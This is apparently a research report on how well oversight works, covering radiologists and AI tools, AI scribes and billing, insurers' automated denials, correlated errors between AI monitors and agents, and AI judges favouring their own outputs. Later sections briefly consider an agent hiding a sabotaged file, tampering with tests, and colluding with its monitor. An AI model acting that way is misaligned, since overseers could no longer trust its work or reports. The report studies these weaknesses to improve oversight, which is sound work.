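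The extra fee helps explain why CAD spread so quickly, but it doesn't explain the missed cancers well. Medicare paid the same amount whether radiologists followed the software's marks or ignored them, so they had no financial reason to agree with it. Automation bias is a better explanation, because a radiologist who is reassured by the absence of a mark may miss a cancer that the software failed to mark.

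Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they were told came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment did not vary anyone's pay. Radiologists may be less careful with test images than with patients, but the result shows that overseers can accept a machine's errors without any financial reason.

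Modern AI has done much better than CAD. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, with no increase in false alarms. The trial did not test financial incentives, but it suggests that much of CAD's poor record was due to the quality of the software, and that human oversight of AI can work well when the tool is good.

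Medicare has since made the CAD payment part of the price of the mammogram. Comparing radiologists' readings before and after this change would have been a limited test of whether the fee affected them, because most American facilities already had CAD by then and the fee had mainly been a reason to buy and use it.

### AI scribes and the size of the bill

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. In the United States, the note also supports the bill. Doctors bill office visits at levels up to 5, and more complex visits pay more. American health systems measure doctors' output in work relative value units. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists a short, simple visit at 1.30 units and a long, complex one at 2.80. Doctors' contracts typically add a bonus that depends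 largely on the units they accumulate.

The doctor who approves the note can therefore earn more if it describes a more complicated visit. This conflict is more direct than the one in mammography, because the money depends on what the note contains. The conflict is weaker under some contracts. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage benefit the insurer first, because the government pays private insurers more for sicker members. The doctor gains only if the insurer shares the money.

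Several studies have found that billing rises when doctors start using AI scribes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (a broader count than the work units in doctors' contracts), worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so some of the increase came from extra visits. Billing per visit rose by 0.04 units, or about $1.30, which for a doctor with 20 visits a week would be less than half of the total increase. Doctors chose when to start, so those who expected to benefit most may have started first.

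Aslim and colleagues found a larger effect in an academic health network that gave doctors access to a scribe at different times, without telling them the exact date beforehand. Output rose by about 35 work units per doctor per month from an average of 226.8. The paper describes this as a rise of about 21%, although 35 is about 15% of 226.8. Doctors had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at the two highest levels. At the rates above, six extra visits, three of them complex, would add about 12 units, so much of the gain remains unexplained.

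Not every study finds an increase. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes an earlier comparison of matched doctors in 12 specialties that found no significant change in relative value units or billing codes. The highest figures tend to come from vendors or their customers. *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites a hospital group that gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. That figure comes from a report on the returns from one vendor's product, and vendors have little reason to publicise customers who gained nothing.

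Longer trends are harder to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new patients' visits billed at high levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points at each system. But the analysis has no comparison group, and scribes were uncommon for much of the period. American billing rules also changed in 2021, and a visit's billing level now depends on the difficulty of the decisions or the time spent.

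### Fuller notes or inflated bills?

A higher bill can be more accurate than the one it replaces. Dai and colleagues explain that busy doctors often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how hard a decision was. A scribe that records everything would correct this, and the bill would rise without any lapse in oversight. Aslim and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that the additional complex visits reflect care that doctors delivered. However, their evidence covers volumes and billing levels, and they did not compare a sample of notes with what happened during the visits.

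After doctors in San Francisco adopted AI scribes, insurers rejected no more of their claims than before. That is mildly reassuring, but an insurer often judges a claim by comparing the billing code with the note. If a scribe overstated the difficulty of a visit and the doctor signed the note, the code and the note would match and the insurer would probably pay. Holmgren and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified) from accurate coding or an increase in services.

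*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) examined whether care changes along with the record, using 20,302 notes from annual visits at two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes written with an AI scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms than other notes. Yet the odds that the doctor responded with a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant were 17% lower than at visits without a scribe in the same period. Human scribes made no detectable difference.

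The notes may still have been accurate, since the scribe may have written down mild symptoms that a doctor would have heard, judged unimportant and left out. But this finding weakens the assumption that a fuller note means the patient received more care. The study did not look at bills or how doctors were paid, so it cannot show whether the difference is related to money.

The strongest evidence of overbilling comes from hospital admissions. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from 2022 to 2025, including diagnoses of anaemia caused by blood loss, which can raise the payment for a birth. At hospitals where this diagnosis was growing fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while the share of admissions with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8%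 to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the diagnosis rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%.

The fast-growing hospitals started with about half the diagnosis rate of the others, so some of the rise may have been real cases they had previously failed to record. Flat transfusion rates do not rule this out, because the newly recorded cases may have been milder ones that did not need blood. Even in 2022 the diagnosis was several times as common as transfusions. An audit is more persuasive. At one hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, a Blue Cross insurer found that fewer than 20% of the cases it checked met the clinical criteria.

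That system was an extreme case, and the insurer that did the audit would save money if the diagnoses were wrong. Wennberg and colleagues link the national rise to AI only through timing. Hospitals were adopting AI scribes and automated coding in the same years, but the insurance claims do not show which software, if any, produced a given diagnosis. Hospitals were billing for increasingly severe cases well before generative AI.

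Nearly everyone who has published on this question has a stake in the answer. Insurers pay the bills, hospitals send them, and vendors advertise the extra revenue. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and says they overlook an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Participants in PHTI's workshop, who included both hospitals and insurers, concluded that AI was raising billing intensity. According to the workshop's report, this would raise spending even if every code were accurate.

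Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated hospitals. That may be true of deliberate fraud, but no one needs to conspire if thousands of doctors use similar software, have similar bonuses and each give the benefit of the doubt to a draft that pays more. The experiments with accountants suggest that people can do this without noticing.

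### How closely doctors check the draft

In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, doctors kept the AI-generated note in 29% of sessions. When they kept it, they left 83% of the text unchanged on average. As they gained experience, they kept more notes and changed less of each one.

Doctors may edit little because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading them closely. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no count of the errors in the drafts or the share that doctors corrected. The trend over time does suggest that money is not the main cause. A doctor's bonus formula presumably stayed much the same during the first year with the scribe, so it cannot easily explain why that doctor edited less in the tenth month than in the second. Growing trust in the scribe could explain the change, as could learning to speak in a way that the scribe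 records accurately.

Changes in workload could make doctors check AI more or less strictly. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study at five American hospitals in which scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and half an extra patient visit a week. Doctors could spend some of the saved time checking the draft. If their employer fills that time with more patients, they will have more notes to check without any extra time to do it.

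*Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 162 discussion threads from clinicians' forums on Reddit. Contributors linked problems with AI notes to billing pressure, lack of time and their own checking habits, as well as to software faults. This is weak evidence about how often any of it happens, because the researchers could not confirm that the contributors were clinicians and deliberately searched for words such as "error" and "hallucination". But the threads do suggest that a study of scribes should measure money and workload together.

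AI scribes offer an unusually good opportunity to check how well doctors review AI output, because they leave a recording. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Auditors would have to work quickly in some places, because the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days.

Such an audit could also help isolate the effect of money if it separated errors that raise the bill from errors that lower it. Suppose auditors find 100 of each in the drafts. A tired doctor, or one who trusts the machine too much, should miss about as many of one kind as of the other. If doctors correct 70 of the errors that would cost them money but only 40 of those that would earn them more, their financial interest is a likely explanation. But a doctor may also notice a missing procedure more easily than an invented symptom. Auditors could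 allow for this by checking salaried doctors who use the same scribe. If the gap appeared only among doctors with bonuses, fatigue and automation bias would be unlikely explanations.

For now, insurers are responding with blunter methods. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit claims by one level unless the records clearly supported them. An insurer that does this also profits from its own check, and doctors must spend time appealing when it reduces an accurate claim.

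### Insurers' doctors and automated denials

American health insurers also employ doctors as overseers. When software suggests refusing to pay for a treatment, a doctor is supposed to review the case before the insurer refuses on medical grounds. The insurer, which is the deployer here, saves money when the doctor agrees with the suggestion.

The best-documented review times come from Cigna, whose doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they refused over two months in 2022, according to a 2023 ProPublica article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong. They reported that a Cigna system compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and procedures the company would cover for those diagnoses, and passed mismatches to the doctors to reject in batches. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the system was simple sorting technology rather than AI.

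At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors for those two months. The doctors had no time to form a view of the software's suggestion, so "automation bias" hardly describes what happened. Workload is the immediate explanation, but the insurer decides how many doctors to employ and how many cases to send them. Its financial interest can therefore weaken the check even if each doctor earns a fixed salary and gains nothing from a denial.

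UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over a different tool, an algorithm called nH Predict. It estimates how long patients will need care in places such as nursing homes after they leave hospital. In November 2023, STAT News reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If that is right, staff had a reason to follow the prediction even if they distrusted it, because their employer measured them against it. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

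Patients' families sued the same month. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported at the time that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the algorithm. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that by late September the case had survived a major challenge and the company had been forced to turn over internal information. The case is still going on, and its central allegations remain unproven. A separate suit over Cigna's system, filed in California in 2023, also at least partly survived an attempt to dismiss it.

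The most commonly repeated figure about nH Predict, a "90% error rate", comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. It covers only appealed denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. PHTI cites figures for Medicare Advantage insurers in general, whose patients appeal only 12% of refusals to authorise care in advance and win 82% of those appeals. For every 1,000 refusals, that means about 120 appeals and 98 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 880, so the true error rate among these refusals could be anywhere from about 10% to far higher. A 90% reversal rate is bad, but the industry's rate is also high, so the figure is weak evidence of what the algorithm added.

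The documents from the lawsuit may show whether reviewers who departed from the algorithm's prediction were more often right, and whether their managers penalised them for departing from it. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the company's financial interest from the effects of time pressure and targets, because the interest reached staff through them.

PHTI describes a federal test in which traditional Medicare, which has historically not required advance approval, uses AI to help review a limited set of services at high risk of waste. The technology companies that run the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent. Because every participating company is paid this way, the test will not show how many of their refusals are due to the payment. Medicare could find out by paying some companies a flat fee per review instead and having other doctors recheck a random sample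 of both groups' decisions.

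## Do monitors and models from one developer miss the same faults?

An AI monitor may miss the same faults as the agent it watches, particularly if one developer built both. Researchers have measured this overlap mostly on exam questions and grading tasks. On those, models from the same developer usually make more similar mistakes than models from different developers. The difference is small, and in some tests it disappears, because rival developers' models also make many of the same mistakes.

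### Why two models make the same mistake

Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a false belief common in that text can end up in models from different companies. They then fine-tune each model by training it further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers. A developer that reuses this material for its agent and its monitor may give both the same tendencies.

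Models can also inherit mistakes from each other. Some developers train a model on another model's answers, or build on a base model that another company has published, and they don't always disclose this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

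Even unrelated models tend to get the same hard questions wrong. A monitor from another developer can avoid mistakes that come from one company's fine-tuning, but it offers much less protection against false claims in public text or cases that are hard for every model.

### Programs that failed together

The worry about shared faults predates today's AI models. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most of the programs produced. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 trial cases,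 the researchers ran all 27 on a million random ones.

Each program was very reliable on its own, but the programs did not fail independently. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations. When some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested one hypothesis, that the programs' failures were statistically independent. Programs that sometimes fail together may still be safer as a group than any one of them alone.

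In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. Of 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is far larger when the points lie almost in a straight line.

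Most of the tools ran only their own developer's models, so comparing tools roughly compares developers. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, but a majority vote of three programs still reduced this to 131.

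In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs from two or more models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The vote achieved only 24% when one model wrote all five programs, which is the case closest to a monitor that is a copy of its agent. In both experiments, the prediction for independent programs assumes that all test inputs are equally hard, so some of the shared failures may occur only because some inputs are harder than others.

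### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so counting their matching answers would not reveal shared flaws. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

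The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is the average chance that the two models would give the same answer to a multiple-choice question if each picked an option at random according to the probabilities it assigns. For a single question, this chance is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these totals over all the questions.

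The next step is to work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

Chance agreement = a·b + (1−a)·(1−b)·m

Here a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1) over all the questions. The first term covers cases in which both models are right. The second covers cases in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA is then:

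CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions, put all their probability on one option per question, and get 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. On 8 of those 10, they choose the same wrong option. They agree on 78 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.78. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. If the models had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would have been about 0.13.

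Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine judge models grading 39 models on 8,707 hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Each graded model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation is fair, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice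 version (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

If a judge model has the wrong answer to a question, it will mark that answer as right whichever model gives it. It can therefore overrate models that share its errors without being biased towards them. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

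Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on a second set of hard reasoning questions. The researchers could not show what caused the trend, and the models they studied are now old.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

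*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether a panel of judges from different companies avoids the problem. Nine judge models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of checks. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

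Some of those errors are debatable, because the annotators often disagreed. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators gave the same answer. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also had the judges choose the better of two responses in a test called RewardBench, and the panel was again worth about two votes.

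Later work found a similar overlap in the errors of newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. As a result, the three judges, though from three different companies, provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

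The pattern also appears outside grading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

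### Does it matter who built the model?

Kim and colleagues have the most data on this. They took questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, including many from the leading companies, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 mostly smaller open models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

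They then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds when the others stay the same. A shared developer added 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on the second leaderboard. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on the second leaderboard (Helm did not have this information for all its models). In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

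Other researchers measured the correlation between two models' errors. Kohli found a slightly higher correlation within model families than between them, though the panel had only two same-family pairs. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a clearer gap among 17 models that interpret images. Hossain and colleagues found almost no gap between pairs of Google's Gemini judges and pairs of frontier judges from different companies.

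The table uses the joint-miss formula to show what these correlations would mean for two checkers that each miss 10% of 1,000 faults. If the checkers were independent, they would both miss the same 10 faults.

| Source | Error correlation, same developer or family | Error correlation, different ones | Faults escaping both, same | Faults escaping both, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.436 | 0.389 | 49 | 45 |
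| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 70 | 58 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | 46 | 48 |

By Kohli's figures, replacing the second checker with one from another developer would catch four more faults, while replacing it with a truly independent one would catch 39 more. The benefit of switching developers may depend on the task. Kohli's gap between same-family and different-family pairs was 0.109 on RewardBench, more than twice the gap on the sentence task. But on a set of response pairs about safety, Hossain and colleagues found the reverse, with an average correlation of 0.32 among three Gemini judges and 0.60 among the GPT, Claude and Grok judges.

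Smaller studies also suggest that having the same developer is a poor predictor of whether two models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were one of Google's Gemma models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found no detectable difference in error similarity between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

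Among leading companies' models, similar ability predicts shared errors better than a shared developer does. On Helm, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy chose the same wrong option about 13.5 points more often than two average models did, which is six times the effect of a shared developer. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a strong judge and a weaker open one.

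Ability explains only part of why models make the same mistakes. On the leaderboard of open models, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than a shared developer or a shared architecture did. Many open models build on each other's published versions, so shared origins probably matter more there. Even on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

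It is also unclear why capable models make such similar errors. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The average correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15, so reinforcement learning alone does not seem to produce the similarity.

A weak monitor makes many more mistakes of its own than a strong one, so the low correlation between strong and weak judges doesn't necessarily make it the better choice. Suppose a strong judge gets 110 of 1,000 verdicts wrong and another judge checks them. With the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, a second strong judge would repeat about 53 of the 110 errors and a weak one about 48. The weak judge would also dispute about 292 of the 890 correct verdicts, compared with 57 for the second strong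 judge. It would therefore catch about five more errors but raise about 235 more false alarms.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Some of this apparent similarity comes from the tests. In the CAPA example, two models each got 80 of 100 questions right. Suppose any model could answer 60 of the questions, and each of these two had an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. On average, both would again be right on 70 questions and wrong on 10. On about a third of those 10, they would choose the same wrong option by chance. Their CAPA score would be 0.23, solely because some questions were easier than others.

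In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues, including Nikhil Garg, had used. Their statistical method, which comes from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess similarity shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

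This method can also hide a real shared flaw. If the flaw makes every model give the same wrong answer to a question, the question looks hard, and the method attributes the shared mistake to difficulty. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them almost vanished, but they reappeared when other companies' models were added. On the leaderboard of open models, some similarity remained after the adjustment, and it followed the models' origins, such as a common contributor or family, rather than the subjects they were good at.

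Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. On the main task, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Many of the shared mistakes were therefore on questions that people did not find especially hard. These mistakes are more worrying for a developer choosing a monitor, because a human reviewer might have caught them.

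Mistakes in an answer key can also make good models look alike. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong option marked as correct. Two good models will both lose marks on all 30. If each also makes 50 unrelated mistakes, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.36. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and on one of those questions they all chose the same option. That could be a false belief shared by all the models or a mistake in the key.

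Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of their answer labels at random and found little effect on the correlation between ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the cases, so a few bad labels hardly mattered. Bad labels could account for much more of the overlap in errors between judges that are right over 90% of the time. They would also help explain why strong judges' errors resemble each other's but not those of weak judges. But in the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

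### From exam questions to an agent's conduct

None of these studies tested monitors on an agent's actions. Their results probably apply best to honest mistakes, such as when an agent deletes a folder because it wrongly took the files to be temporary.

Even for unintentional mistakes, the overlap could be smaller in monitoring than in exams. Models taking an exam all answer the same question from scratch, whereas a monitor sees what the agent did and often what happened next. Goel and colleagues point out that checking a solution can be easier than producing one. A monitor that would have made the agent's mistake might still recognise it from an error message.

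The similarity of two models' exam errors is weak evidence about whether one will notice the other's deliberate misconduct, because an agent that hides a sabotaged file has not made a mistake about what it is doing. Detection depends more on how well the agent hides the file and what the monitor can see. Exam scores would not predict collusion between the two models either.

A monitor's instructions may matter as much as its origin. According to *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding unexpected behaviour in agents' records, developers cannot assume AI judges will catch kinds of misconduct that the judges were not prepared to recognise. Suppose a developer gives monitors from three companies the same list of things to look for, and the list omits tampering with tests. All three may miss such tampering, even if they make entirely different mistakes on exams.

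Exams could also understate the problem, because they consist mostly of ordinary questions and serious misconduct may be unusual. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, than on ordinary inputs. The extra overlap between programs from the same model was also roughly twice as large on edge cases. A developer that chose its monitor by comparing performance on routine cases could therefore underestimate how often the monitor and the agent would fail together on rare ones.

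## Do AI judges favour their own outputs, their relatives or their makers?

An AI judge can recognise a fault in an output and still score the output leniently. The best-studied form of this leniency is self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own outputs. Some models show it, but much of what early studies measured had other causes, and several careful tests have found none. Some models also favour closely related models or the company that made them.

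### Comparing a judge's scores with verified labels

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tend to recognise and favour their own summaries of news articles. Fine-tuning that changed how well a model recognised its own text also changed how strongly it preferred that text, which suggests that recognition contributes to the preference.

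People can reasonably disagree about which of two summaries is better, so later researchers turned to tasks with answers they could check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write programs for 177 problems. Each model then judged whether each program would pass each of many tests, and the researchers ran the programs to find the true answers.

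Suppose a judge's own programs fail 200 tests and the judge marks 30 of those as passed, a miss rate of 15%. Programs by unrelated models fail 1,000 tests, and the judge marks 100 of those as passed, a miss rate of 10%. The self-preference ratio is 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models' programs, including its own, has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, compared with 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two low miss rates. On a second set of tasks, with simple rules such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but chance could explain all but two of them.

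Pombal and colleagues had no known correct answers for medical conversations, so they used the majority vote of five judge models. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4 points out of 100, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models. Two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

### Are the judge's own answers simply better?

A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the strongest judges chose their own, they were right 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the task.

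The same judges did badly when their own answers were wrong. When only the other model had solved a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

Even the 86% may overstate self-preference, since a judge that could not solve a problem might choose a plausible wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to vote again. They counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

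On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54%, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. So 20 of the 54 percentage points depended on who wrote the answer, although this figure comes from only 20 wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons with many models, self-preference measured with the newer method was only 10.4% of what the older method would have reported.

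Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the experiment with news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave 18 to 23 points less support to their own inferior summaries than to those of other models, the opposite of self-preference. Larger models often kept more of the bias than smaller ones. On general-knowledge questions, for example, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. Most of the models in the study were small and all are now old, so the 10.4% average may not apply to current frontier models.

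GPT-5's high ratio in the programming test is harder to dismiss, because it already compares the judge's misses on its own failures with its misses on other models' failures. To test whether strong models write bugs that are harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5 missed none of its own failures in the easiest group, but its ratio was between 7 and 15 in the other three. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias.

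A high ratio still doesn't prove leniency, because a model that misread a problem when it wrote a program may misread it again when it grades the program. Roytburg's team partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with only the substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

Two other studies found no self-preference after controlling for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges scored selections that they and other models had made. Kimi K2.6 appeared to favour itself the most, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Once the analysis allowed for this, it found no significant self-preference on any measure, though the judges varied considerably.

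*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in which models preferred AI-written prose to human prose more strongly than people did. The models' extra preference for their own prose was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points. The author discloses a business interest in the question, as the owner of a company that measures how AI models describe brands. If the result is right, a judge from another company would be just as susceptible to well-written AI prose.

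### Relatives and students

A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to separate from the quality of that family's answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. A simple comparison of how often each judge supported its own family and how often it supported the others made the Qwen judge seem biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

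The researchers instead compared how well the same answers did with different judges. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
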